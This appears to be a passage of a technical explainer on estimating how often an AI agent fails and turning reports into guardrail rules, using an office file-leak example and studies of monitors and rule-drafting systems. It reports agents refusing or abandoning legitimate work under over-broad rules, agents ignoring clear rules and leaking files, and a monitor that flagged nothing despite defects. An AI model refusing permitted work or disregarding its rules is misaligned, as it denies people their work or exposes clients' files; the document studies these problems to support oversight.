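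Suppose two of the 60 sampled shares are improper. The broad rule against sharing any files would have wrongly prohibited the other 58. All 20 reports in the inbox supported that rule, but its estimated accuracy from the sample is 3%, and at most about 12% after allowing for chance. Even a sample with no improper shares, which has about an 8% chance of occurring, would justify rejecting the rule.

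The same 60 shares are too few to judge the narrow rule for client-marked files. Only 50 shares in 1,000 meet the rule's condition, so the sample will include about three of them. Judging this rule would require a random sample of hundreds of shares.

A better approach is to check some kinds of case more often than others and correct for this afterwards. For example, the reviewer might check all 20 reported shares and one in ten of the 980 unreported ones, then count each unreported share in the sample as ten.

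| | Shares | Checked | Improper among those checked | Each counts as | Estimated improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Unreported | 980 | 98 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 118 | 22 | | 40 |

The weighted estimate is 40 improper shares out of 1,000, or 4%, which is correct. Without the weights, the operator would conclude that 22 of 118, or 19%, were improper. Each case's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the operator has to record that chance when drawing the sample.

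The reviewer can learn more from the same 98 checks by concentrating on suspicious cases. Of the 980 unreported shares, 31 meet the narrow rule's condition, so the reviewer could check all of these and 67 of the other 949. The 31 would turn out to include 19 improper shares and 12 proper ones. Adding the 19 reported leaks that met the condition makes 50 cases, and the narrow rule would have been right in 38 of them, or 76%. The typical error in the estimated total would also fall, from about 13 leaks to fewer than 4.

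The operator shouldn't skip the 949 altogether, because new kinds of failure will turn up there. But any leak found among the 67 would add 14 to the estimate, so a single one shouldn't prompt a strong reaction.

Cancer researchers have used a similar design. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, wanted to know how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers also examined the records of 200 patients drawn at random and found 31 recurrences, of which 19 were not among the 64. Those 19 came from 188 sampled patients without a confirmed report, and there were 965 such patients in all. The estimate is:

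64 + 19 × 965/188 = 161.5

The hospitals had therefore reported about 40% of recurrences. The 95% interval is 130 to 204, compared with 113 to 206 for the random sample alone, so including the reports made the estimate more precise despite their bias. The method requires no assumption about why some recurrences went unreported.

This method assumes that the sample is independent of the reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected can't affect whether people volunteer. In the office, colleagues who knew that a reviewer would check a sample might not bother to report problems themselves.

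The reviewer must also label cases correctly, because even a few false alarms matter when failures are rare. If the reviewer wrongly labels 2% of proper shares improper, that adds about 19 false leaks to the 40 real ones. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the design to imperfect tests, but the operator needs to know the error rates. Having a second reviewer check every share labelled improper is probably simpler, since there will be few of them.

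Audits are weakest for very rare failures. If 60 random shares include no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. If an agent deletes a client's folder once in 50,000 actions, an audit sample will almost certainly not include a deletion, so the operator will have to rely on reports to learn of one.

### Adding automated review

A language model can review all 1,000 shares for very little money, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 30 of the 40 improper shares and 48 of the 960 proper ones. It has then flagged 7.8% of all shares, almost double the true rate of 4%. The correction for two error rates that worked for GPT-4's verdicts on plans works here too. With a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it gives (7.8% − 5%)/(75% − 5%) = 4%. But because so few shares are improper, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the operator had measured that rate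 as 3%, the corrected estimate would be 6.7%, and with 7% it would be 1.2%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points takes about 450 correctly labelled proper shares, far more work than the audit of 60.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of case hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The team measured the model's errors on 164 pairs and applied the resulting correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the team had to assume that the error rates were the same for those comparisons. An operator who measures a monitor's errors on leaks to designers and applies them to payroll files makes the same assumption.

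*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, PPI++, which uses the reviewer's sample as the basic estimate and the model only to adjust it:

estimate = failure share in sample + *λ* × (flagged share in all cases − flagged share in sample)

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random shares and finds that 3 are improper. The model flagged 6 of those 100 but 7.8% of all shares, so the sample seems to contain slightly fewer suspicious shares than usual, and the estimate should go up. The increase is the 1.8-point difference multiplied by a factor *λ*, which depends on how closely the model's flags follow the reviewer's labels. Here the best *λ* is about 0.37, so the estimate is 3% + 0.37 × 1.8% = 3.7%. If the flags were unrelated to the labels, the best *λ* would be near zero and the estimate would stay near 3%.

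The model brings a modest gain: 100 human checks with it give about as precise an estimate as 135 without it. The operator might do better to use the model to choose what the reviewer reads. The reviewer would check all 78 flagged shares and one in ten of the rest, and the results would be weighted as before.

None of these corrections works if the monitor never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With no flags, the first correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true failure rate.

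This happened because the check marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed test. In another set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but those notes could not affect the result. An operator should confirm that known failures produce flags before trying to correct a monitor's output.

### Using the overlap between two channels

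Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An operator can treat user reports and an automated monitor as the two catches. Suppose people report 20 leaks, the monitor finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 20 reported leaks, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all leaks, then its 24 are 60% of 40. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

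estimated total = (number in first list × number in second list)/number in both

The estimate is 20 × 24/12 = 40, which is correct. The two lists contain 32 different leaks, so 8 are on neither. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 21 × 25/13 − 1 = 39.4.

The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to find a leak whether or not somebody reported it. This is often false because some leaks are more conspicuous than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 are conspicuous, and people report 80% of these while the monitor finds 90%. Of the 20 obscure leaks, people report 20% and the monitor finds 30%. The lists still contain 20 and 24 leaks, but on average 15.6 are now on both, and the estimate falls to 480/15.6 = 31. The operator would underestimate the number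 of leaks by about a quarter. Estimating the conspicuous and obscure leaks separately and adding the results would give the right answer, but only if the operator could tell which were which.

Channels can also depend on each other in the opposite way. If people stop reporting leaks that they know the monitor has caught, the overlap shrinks. With 8 leaks on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would rise to 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an example from mathematics. Earlier researchers had counted citations by searching for results cited by label and for results cited by name. Authors need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped very little and the estimated total was too high.

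Failing to recognise matches has the same effect. If a wrong date or file name makes 3 of the 12 leaks on both lists look like different events, the estimate rises from 40 to 53.

Public databases are poorly suited to this method. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. An incident that no newspaper covers will probably be missing from both, so their overlap would make press coverage look more complete than it is.

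In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents' logs. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions, with more than 300 actions in each run. Two activity logs lost records when the relay programs they passed through stopped for 15 to 45 seconds. The third source was the system's final state, including the messages it had sent. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from all three sources.

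With all three sources, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, which failed at the same moments, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly when the laptop was asleep or low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the success rate drops to 90%, which is too low to show that the method met the study's target.

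Theodoro also simulated losses to see how the method fails. When the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time. The interval was hardly wider than before, so the operator would have had no warning. In another test, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%. An operator therefore has to judge independence from how the channels work. A monitor that reads the agent's log can reasonably be paired with a client who complains about a leaked file, but not with another monitor that reads the same log.

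A random audit sample solves the problem of independence because the draw doesn't depend on who reported what. In the Atlanta study, applying the Chapman formula to the hospitals' reports and the random sample gave 159 recurrences, close to the 161.5 from the better method. But an operator who can draw such a sample has little reason to use the overlap formula. The formula is most useful when a second channel already exists and nobody has time for an audit. It also counts only failures, so it can't show how many proper shares a rule would block.

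### Giving a range

An operator with no audit, no second channel and no time to create either can give only a range without making further assumptions. With 20 verified reports from 1,000 shares, there were between 20 and 1,000 leaks. This range is too wide to be useful as an estimate, but it shows how much any narrower answer depends on assumptions.

Dividing the number of reports by the lowest and highest plausible reporting rates narrows the range. If people report between 25% and 80% of leaks, 20 reports imply between 25 and 80 leaks. Those limits are hard to justify, however. The reporting rates of 2% to 18% from Hazell and Shakir's review of drug safety would imply between 111 and 1,000 leaks at the office, and 1,000 is the total number of shares in the log. The operator's own history is a better basis for the limits. For example, earlier audits may show what share of the leaks they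 found had already been reported.

A range for the reporting rate can still answer some questions, such as whether leaks fell. Suppose reports fall from 20 one month to 12 the next, and the number of shares stays the same. If the reporting rate was between 40% and 60% in both months, there were 33 to 50 leaks in the first month and 20 to 30 in the second, so leaks fell wherever in that range the rates were. If the rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 80%, the ranges are 25 to 80 and 15 to 48. These overlap, so leaks may have risen while people reported fewer of them. These ranges cover only uncertainty about reporting, and chance error would widen them.

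*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar bounds, developed by the economist Charles Manski, for comparisons based on incident databases. The interval around any difference between systems widens as the share of incidents that may have gone unreported increases.

The same approach works for doubts about independence. In the office example, 8 leaks escaped both people and the monitor if the two found leaks independently. If a report might instead make the odds that the monitor also found the leak up to twice as high, up to 16 leaks would have escaped both, and the total would be between 40 and 48. Theodoro tried this on the 277 runs, allowing the odds to be up to 1.5 times as high. The new intervals contained the true count in 271 runs and were about a quarter wider than the original intervals. This is encouraging, although Theodoro chose the limit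 of 1.5 after seeing the results.

If a range includes both values that would justify a rule and values that would not, the operator has good reason to spend five hours on an audit. If the audit found 2 improper shares in 60, the operator could estimate that at most about 115 leaks occurred that month, without assuming a reporting rate.

### Which method to use

An operator with a complete log should usually start with a small audit sample, since most of the other methods compare failures only with other failures. The methods that take less work can help the operator decide which cases to sample more heavily.

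| Question | Method | What it needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which combinations stand out among the reports? | Disproportionality | Reports sorted into categories | People are not especially likely to report that combination |
| Which group has more failures than average? | Over-representation compared with use | Reports, and each group's share of use | No group over-reports by more than a stated amount |
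| How often does the agent fail, and how often would a rule be right? | Audit sample, weighted if selection was unequal | A complete log and a reviewer's time | The reviewer's labels are correct |
| Can a large log make a small audit more precise? | Automated review, adjusted with the audit | A model's labels for every case | The audit is random, and the model's flags follow the reviewer's labels |
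| How many failures did both channels miss? | Capture–recapture | Two lists with reliable matching | The channels find failures independently |
| Does the conclusion hold whatever people left unreported? | Range | Verified reports and a log | The reporting rate lies within stated limits |

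## Turning a group of reports into a candidate rule

An operator who has checked the reports and drawn an audit sample knows roughly how often the agent leaks files and which ones. Before drafting a rule, the operator has to find out why the leaks happen, because many failures occur even though a suitable rule already exists.

### Was a rule missing?

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, sorted a customer-service agent's failures by whether any existing sentence in the policy or rules would have prevented them if the agent had followed it. The agent runs on a small open model, serves simulated retail and airline customers, and looks up the company's policy in separate documents. The same model judged failed conversations using the key parts of the transcript, the correct outcome and a record of which documents the agent had opened. Its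 715 usable answers fell into four groups.

| Cause | Share of failures | The leaked price list, for example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the case | 43.8% | Nothing in the instructions mentions contractors | Write a rule |
| The agent never loaded the rule | 3.9% | The rule is in a document that the agent did not open | Make the agent open it |
| The rule was unclear or wrong | 8.7% | "Be careful with sensitive files" | Rewrite or delete it |
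| The agent had a clear rule and did not follow it | 43.6% | The agent read the rule and sent the file anyway | Enforce the rule outside the model, or retrain |

The percentages are rough because the model was judging its own failures, and Zhang and colleagues call it an unreliable editor. But the percentages still suggest that an operator who answers every report with a new rule will often add an instruction the agent already had.

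A second instruction can help if it is more specific. For failures of the last kind, the team's system kept the old rule and added one that named the step the agent had missed, such as checking a flight's status before offering compensation. But training made the agent more consistent than the new rules did. On tasks the original agent had solved every time, an agent with only the new rules succeeded in 87% of retail attempts and 93% of airline attempts, compared with 95% and 99% for an agent with only the training. On tasks the original agent had never solved, the new rules did better, succeeding in 44% of retail attempts and 27% of airline attempts, compared with 25% and 5% for training. An operator who can't retrain the model can move the check into a guardrail that runs as ordinary code, so the check happens even when the model doesn't follow the rule.

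The symptom in a report can mislead whoever writes the rule. In one airline case, the agent charged a customer $100 for two extra bags that should have been free. The policy already had a rule about baggage fees, but it was in the document on booking flights, and the agent had opened only the document on changing them. The first repair told the agent to open both. The system also copied the allowance formula into the document on changes. This was sensible because the agent still opened the booking document in only 40% of baggage conversations, up from 30%.

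*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that "unclear or wrong" covers. A rule can misstate what people want, as the airline policy did by compensating only customers who asked to change their flight. Or it can rest on a false assumption about the world, such as that staff mark every client's file.

Some failures can be fixed without changing a rule. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that investigates outages, and a process that assigns each recurring failure to the smallest component that could be changed to fix it. This might be a written procedure, a tool that returned bad data, an outdated record of who owns a service, or, if the grader was wrong, the scoring guide. If the office's register lists an agreement that the designer never signed, someone should correct the register.

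### How broad the rule should be

Suppose the price list leaked because no rule covered it. The narrowest rule forbids sending that file to that designer, and will probably never prevent another leak. Each condition the operator removes makes the rule cover more cases, including more legitimate ones. The table adds three rules to the two from the office example.

| Refuse to send | Shares refused | Leaks stopped | Proper shares refused | Rule accuracy |
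|---|---|---|---|---|
| This price list to this designer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Client-marked files to contractors without an agreement (the narrow rule) | 50 | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| Client-marked files to any contractor | 200 | 39 | 161 | 20% |
| Any file to contractors without an agreement | 300 | 39 | 261 | 13% |
| Any file to any contractor (the broad rule) | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 4% |

Dropping either condition from the narrow rule stops one more leak a month and refuses at least 149 more proper shares. Someone reading only the inbox would not see these extra refusals, because at least 19 of the 20 reports fit each of the last four rules.

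Language models make the same mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model reviewed each new rule twice, each time looking for a different customer for whom following the rule would violate the policy. The system blocked the rule if both reviews found one, which happened for 30 of 220 edits. For 21 of those 30, at least one review found that the rule forbade something the policy allows. An operator can easily make the same check by asking a colleague for a case in which the proposed rule would be a nuisance.

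A more systematic approach is to compare a failure with a similar success. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, recommend looking for a pair that differs in only one relevant respect. If the agent sent the same price list to a printer who had signed an agreement, and nobody minded, the agreement probably explains the difference. If the cases also differ in other ways, the operator needs more pairs to separate the explanations. Li and Zhao offer worked examples and no experiment, but their advice follows from the table. The rule should keep the conditions that separate leaks from proper shares, and the operator can't identify those conditions without looking at some proper shares.

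Labelled cases also accumulate slowly when a rule is too narrow. The narrow rule applies to 50 shares a month, and the rule about one price list may never apply again, in which case a gate that requires evidence would never admit it.

### Writing exceptions into the rule

A rule can be broad and still leave room for legitimate work if it includes its exceptions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, drafted rules from 461 failed runs of coding agents, using five fields. In the office, such a rule might read:

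- **When:** the agent is about to send a client-marked file to a contractor.
- **Do not:** send it.
- **Unless:** the contractor has signed an agreement.
- **Instead:** ask the account manager, and continue with the rest of the task.
- **Apply at:** the point just before sending.

The 461 runs produced 461 findings, which the pair's method merged into 15 rules. Before each instruction, the agent loads only the rules for the kind of work it is about to do. The rules are advice in the model's context and can't block an action.

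Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks, each with one step designed to provoke misbehaviour, and ran every task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, and in none without them. The share of runs in which it handled everything correctly still rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%.

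That is a good trade for these tasks, but it may not be for ordinary work, where far fewer requests contain a trap. Some of the refusals probably occurred because all 461 runs used for drafting were failures. The exceptions had to come from the task instructions, because the runs could not show how often the forbidden action was harmless. An operator who drafts rules from complaints has the same problem.

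### How LiSA drafts policies from a day's reports

LiSA, the guardrail that stores policies in plain language, automates the drafting. Kim and colleagues describe the nightly procedure in enough detail to follow it:

1. The system puts all of the day's reported mistakes, with the corrected decisions, into a single prompt.
2. A language model turns them into at most three general policies, each recommending that the guardrail allow or refuse something. The prompt tells it to avoid names and wording from particular cases.
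3. A program compares the new policies with the stored ones and groups those with similar meanings. It keeps the most typical wording in each group and adds up the group's support and contradiction counts.
4. Separately, the program groups similar reported cases. Where a group contains both cases to allow and cases to refuse, it writes a local rule for each side, listing the features that differ.

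The quality of the drafting matters. With a weaker model in step 2, LiSA's final score fell from 0.96 to 0.92 out of 1.

Step 4 is meant to repair policies that are too broad. Kim and colleagues justify it with a formula for how much a finer distinction could help. Suppose a policy covers a share *w* of all cases, and the right decision is to refuse in a share *r* of those. A single decision for all of them must be wrong for one side or the other, and at best it is wrong for the smaller side:

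largest possible gain = *w* × min(*r*, 1 − *r*)

The largest possible gain is zero if all the covered cases need the same decision, and it grows as the policy covers more cases or the split becomes more even. For all 1,000 contractor shares, *w* is 1 and *r* is 0.04, so the largest possible gain is 0.04, or 40 shares. Allowing everything makes 40 mistakes. Refusing the 50 shares that meet the narrow rule's condition and allowing the other 950 makes 14 mistakes, so this distinction achieves 26 of the possible 40. Further distinctions could prevent at most 12 mistakes among the 50 and 2 among the 950, so the operator should look for the next one among the 50. The formula counts a leak and a delayed file as equally bad, but the operator may not.

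In practice LiSA uses a cruder test. Two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create local rules. These rules skip the gate that broad policies must pass, so a single mistaken report can produce one. The features listed to distinguish the cases can also be accidental. For example, one pair of local rules concerned telling others that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. The first listed difference was sensible: sharing was acceptable for ordinary lectures and interfaith dialogue but not for fringe groups with radical beliefs. The second, that Emily had "expressed concern" in one case and Sarah had "shared her growing fears" in the other, was accidental.

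The method also needs reports of mistakes in both directions. While the office has no rule about contractors, every report describes a leak, so every label is "refuse". With no mixed groups, LiSA would write only broad policies at the point when the operator most needs to know where those policies should stop applying.

### How VEPA edits executable rules

VEPA, Nguyen and colleagues' guardrail with rules that ordinary code can check, looks for such boundaries differently. After each batch of labelled events, it separates those the current rules got wrong or left undecided from those they got right. A language model receives examples of both and proposes a patch, which can add, delete or rewrite rules, split a rule into narrower ones, and merge rules that make the same decision.

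A program then checks the patch. It rejects the patch if any rule uses a field or value outside the fixed vocabulary, or if two rules could give opposite answers to the same event. Suppose the office already allows files to go to designers, and the patch refuses to send client-marked files to contractors without an agreement. Both rules would apply to a client-marked file for a designer who is a contractor without an agreement, so the program rejects the patch, even if no such share has ever occurred. It returns the example to the language model, which might propose limiting the older rule to unmarked files.

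The system scores each patch that passes on how many failures it repairs and how much correct behaviour it preserves. It tries up to 30 patches and discards a patch if another scores higher on one measure and at least as high on the other. From the rest, it chooses the patch whose lower score is highest. The table applies this method to the office, using simple percentages in place of VEPA's more complicated score.

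| Candidate | Leaks repaired | Proper shares still allowed | Weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Broad rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow rule | 95% | 99% | 95% |

The narrow rule scores much better than the broad one only because someone has labelled the proper shares. In most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the system received labels for a random half of all events, including those it had handled correctly. The broad rule would score higher on the inbox reports alone, because none of them counts against it.

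VEPA's main limitation is its fixed vocabulary. If the event record has no field for confidentiality agreements, no patch can express the narrow rule. LiSA can describe any distinction in words, but a language model must then judge each time whether the words apply. VEPA records missing information as "unknown". If a rule that refuses files when the agreement status is "not signed" also counts "unknown" as not signed, it will refuse every file for a contractor whose status nobody has entered.

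### What counts as support for a rule

Both systems keep support and contradiction counts for each rule, but the counts mean different things. When LiSA drafts a policy, it counts each report in that day's batch as support if the report's corrected label matches the policy's recommendation, and as a contradiction otherwise. It does this whether or not the policy applies to the report.

Suppose eight reports arrive in one day. Four are about client files sent to contractors without an agreement, and two of those files were price lists for freelancers. Two are about payroll files sent to the wrong manager, and two are about invoices that the agent wrongly refused to send. The language model writes three policies.

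| Policy | LiSA's starting counts | Reports to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuse client files to contractors without an agreement | 6 for, 2 against | 4 for, 0 against |
| B: refuse price lists to freelancers without an agreement | 6 for, 2 against | 2 for, 0 against |
| C: allow invoices to existing customers | 2 for, 6 against | 2 for, 0 against |
| A and B merged | 12 for, 4 against | 4 for, 0 against |

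The payroll reports count for policy A and the invoice reports count against it, although none of them involved a contractor. Policy C starts with much more evidence against it than for it, only because there were more leaks than refusals that day. Merging A and B then adds their counts, so eight reports are counted as sixteen. Agreement stays at 75%, but the evidence looks twice as strong, as it would if the operator had failed to merge duplicate reports.

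An example in Kim and colleagues' paper suggests that such totals can grow large: one policy about sharing public information had 170 supporting and 2 contradicting counts. The simulation had 500 cases, and the system received feedback only on its mistakes. If each count were a separate report, the guardrail would have been wrong in more than a third of the cases, which seems too many for a system that kept improving. LiSA probably counted some reports more than once, unless it also counted correct decisions. Counts become more meaningful once a policy is in use, because LiSA then updates them from feedback on cases in which the guardrail consulted that policy.

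VEPA's counts correspond more closely to rule accuracy. The system runs each rule over every labelled event collected so far and counts only those that meet the rule's condition. When an edit changes a rule, the system recounts from the beginning. Suppose an audit of 60 shares found two leaks. The broad rule has 2 cases for it and 58 against. If both leaks and one proper share meet the narrow rule's condition, the narrow rule has 2 for and 1 against. These counts correctly show that the narrow rule is much better, but that there is far less evidence about it.

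Careful counting doesn't remove reporting bias. If the 19 reported leaks that meet the condition were added to those three audited shares, the narrow rule's record would become at least 19 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the events that inspired a rule later count in its favour. As a stricter alternative, they suggest counting only events not used to draft the rule.

### Asking the person responsible

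A person who knows the work can spot a bad rule that the counts support. In Diviner, each written procedure has an owner, usually in the team that runs the relevant service. Ghosh and colleagues use a program to group recurring failures and draft a change, which must pass automatic checks and a replay of past incidents. The owner then sees the exact edit, the cases that prompted it, the replay results and anything that got worse, and can approve, revise or reject the change.

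In more than 100 rounds, this process proposed about 30 new procedures, and owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. The high rate might mean that the earlier checks remove most bad drafts, or that owners approve anything that passes those checks. Procedures scored 20% to 40% higher after an update, but the team thinks there have been too few incidents since then to establish a lasting benefit. Diviner only advises engineers, so a bad procedure wastes their time but doesn't block anyone's work the way a bad guardrail rule would.

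Thirty proposals are few enough for people to read carefully, and an office with 20 reports a month would have even fewer, so there is little reason to skip this step. The account manager would probably see that the broad rule stops the designers from working, although no report mentions this. The manager who dislikes freelancers might approve the rule for that reason, so someone from the project staff should read it too.

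### When prohibitions pile up

Li and Zhao complain that organisations tend to respond to each incident with another prohibition, without revising their understanding of the decision. Rules also accumulate, as in Zhang and colleagues' system, where two rounds of edits lengthened the agent's policy documents by 69% for retail and 83% for airlines. They cite research showing that models follow instructions less reliably as the instructions get longer and more numerous. Loading only the relevant documents helps, but a bad rule still does harm whenever it is loaded.

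Li and Zhao propose asking which fact the agent misjudged. In one of their examples, a support agent keeps expressing sympathy to a customer who only wants to know the amount of a refund. Other customers want to be heard first, so "Stop sympathising" would be a poor rule. The agent should instead work out which of the two this customer wants, and if it can't tell, it should ask or pass the case to a person. After a later failure, the operator checks whether the facts already in the rule can explain it. If they can, the rule's boundary needs to move; otherwise, the rule is missing a fact.

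The two leaks that the office's narrow rule misses need different fixes. Suppose one was a client-marked file sent to a contractor whose agreement covered a different client. The rule already asks about agreements, so the operator can change "without an agreement" to "without an agreement covering this client". The other was a client's file that nobody had marked. Rewording the present condition would not catch it, and prohibiting all unmarked files would stop most of the office's work. It would be better to have staff or a program mark the files.

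Merging rules shortens the list but can restrict more behaviour than the original rules did. If one rule covers designers without an agreement and another covers photographers, replacing them with a single rule about contractors also restricts translators, about whom nobody has complained. Dai and Wang's method absorbs a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour and keeps the specific rule's exceptions. That is safer than LiSA's test of similar wording, because nearly identical sentences can cover different cases.

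Rewriting a rule can also make it mishandle cases that the old version got right. When a new version kept less than 80% of the old rule's words, Zhang and colleagues' system ran three more reviews and blocked the rewrite if two of them found such a case.

Harmful rules should be removed, but it can be hard to tell which rule is responsible. Agents often recite whatever rules they have loaded, so a mention of a rule is weak evidence that it caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed a new rule from a batch only if a task succeeded at least four fewer times in six attempts than before and the agent cited the rule in at least two of the failures. They removed five rules this way, including one that had extended a procedure for basic-economy tickets to other cabins.

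It is harder to decide when a rule is no longer needed. If the log shows that the narrow rule hasn't applied to any share for a year, perhaps because every contractor has now signed an agreement, removing it changes nothing for now. But if the rule still refuses 50 files a month and nobody reports a leak, the rule may be working, or people may have stopped reporting. Li and Zhao warn that a set of rules can look finished when it isn't because people have stopped reporting. A reviewer should check some of the refused files before anyone retires the rule.

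The operator should keep a retired rule on file with the reports that led to it. Diviner, for example, can disable an outdated procedure without altering the records of past investigations that used it. Without such a record, someone could write the same rule again after the next leaked price list, without knowing why a colleague had removed it.

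## Computing a lower bound and choosing a threshold

The simplest gate admits a candidate rule if a high enough percentage of its cases support it. A rule that was right in the only case checked scores 100%, and so does a rule that was right in fifty cases out of fifty, although the evidence for the second is much better. A lower bound on accuracy accounts for this difference. By a standard calculation, the first rule's accuracy is very probably above 22% and the second's is very probably above 94%.

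A calculation like this assumes that the labels are correct and that the labelled cases are a random sample of those the rule will apply to. Complaints are not such a sample, though an audit can provide one.

### Scores that ignore the amount of evidence

Some systems that update AI agents still rely on plain averages. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests each proposed lesson on a set of cases before adding it to the agent's memory. The paper's theoretical analysis uses confidence bounds, but the working system keeps a lesson if its average benefit is large enough and its average harm is small enough, whether it was tested on three cases or 300.

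Other systems use a score that rises with each confirmation. *Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) starts each new fact at 0.5. A confirmation removes 70% of the remaining doubt, and a contradiction lowers the score by 30%. Facts that reach 0.85 can go into the agent's system prompt, and one confirmation is enough, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. If later cases alternately contradict and confirm the fact, its score goes from 0.85 to 0.60, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.88. A fact that is wrong half the time therefore qualifies again after every confirmation. The score does not measure accuracy, though the system has other safeguards, including a language model that vets each fact.

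*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) uses a better estimate, which adds imaginary successes and failures to the real ones. With one of each added, a rule that was right in its only case scores 2/3, or 67%, and a rule that was right in all fifty of its cases scores 51/52, or 98%. These are sensible guesses about the next case, but the first rule would still pass a 55% threshold after a single case.

### Deriving the Beta lower bound

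Let *θ* be the rule accuracy, which the operator does not know. Before seeing any cases, treat every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. If the accuracy is *θ*, the probability of a particular series of *s* supporting and *c* contradicting cases is:

*θ*^*s* × (1 − *θ*)^*c*

Since every accuracy was equally likely at the start, this expression also gives the relative probability of each accuracy after seeing the cases. Scaled to total 1, it is the Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *c* + 1. The lower bound is the point below which a small share *δ* of that distribution lies. With *δ* = 0.05, there is a 95% probability that the accuracy is above the bound. A spreadsheet can calculate this bound with BETA.INV(0.05, *s*+1, *c*+1).

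If there are no contradictions, the operator doesn't need a spreadsheet. The share of the distribution below a value *L* is then *L*^(*s*+1). Setting this equal to *δ* gives:

lower bound = *δ*^(1/(*s* + 1))

One supporting case gives 0.05^(1/2) = 0.22, and fifty give 0.05^(1/51) = 0.94.

The uniform prior matters most when there are few cases, and it may be too generous. An operator whose earlier drafts mostly failed could start each new rule with two imaginary contradictions. A rule without real contradictions would then need 121 supporting cases instead of 58 to reach a lower bound of 0.95.

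### How much evidence different bounds require

The Beta bound is one of several in common use. This table shows how many supporting cases a rule needs to reach each threshold if no case contradicts it and *δ* is 0.05.

| Threshold | Beta | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 29 | 25 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 59 | 52 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 299 | 268 | about 15,000 |

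The narrow rule blocks sharing client-marked files with contractors who have no agreement, and 50 shares a month in the office meet its condition. If a reviewer labelled all of them and the rule was right every time, the Beta lower bound would reach 0.99 in six months, while Hoeffding's would take 25 years. If the only labels came from a monthly audit of 60 random shares, only about three a month would meet the condition, and the Beta bound for the same perfect rule would take more than a year and a half to reach even 0.95.

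Hoeffding's bound subtracts an allowance from the observed accuracy:

lower bound = observed accuracy − √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*))

The allowance depends only on *n*, the number of cases, because the formula uses the largest possible variation, which occurs when a rule is right half the time. A rule that is right 99% of the time produces much steadier results, and the Beta bound reflects this. For a record without contradictions, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − threshold) under the Beta bound, but with the square of 1/(1 − threshold) under Hoeffding's. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the Beta requirement by about 10 and the Hoeffding requirement by 100.

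Hoeffding's bound works for any score between fixed limits, such as a quality rating from 0 to 1, but it can require many cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated a gate based on it. The helpful updates improved performance by 0.25, five times the required minimum. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases for each measure, the gate accepted only 52.6% of the helpful updates. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them.

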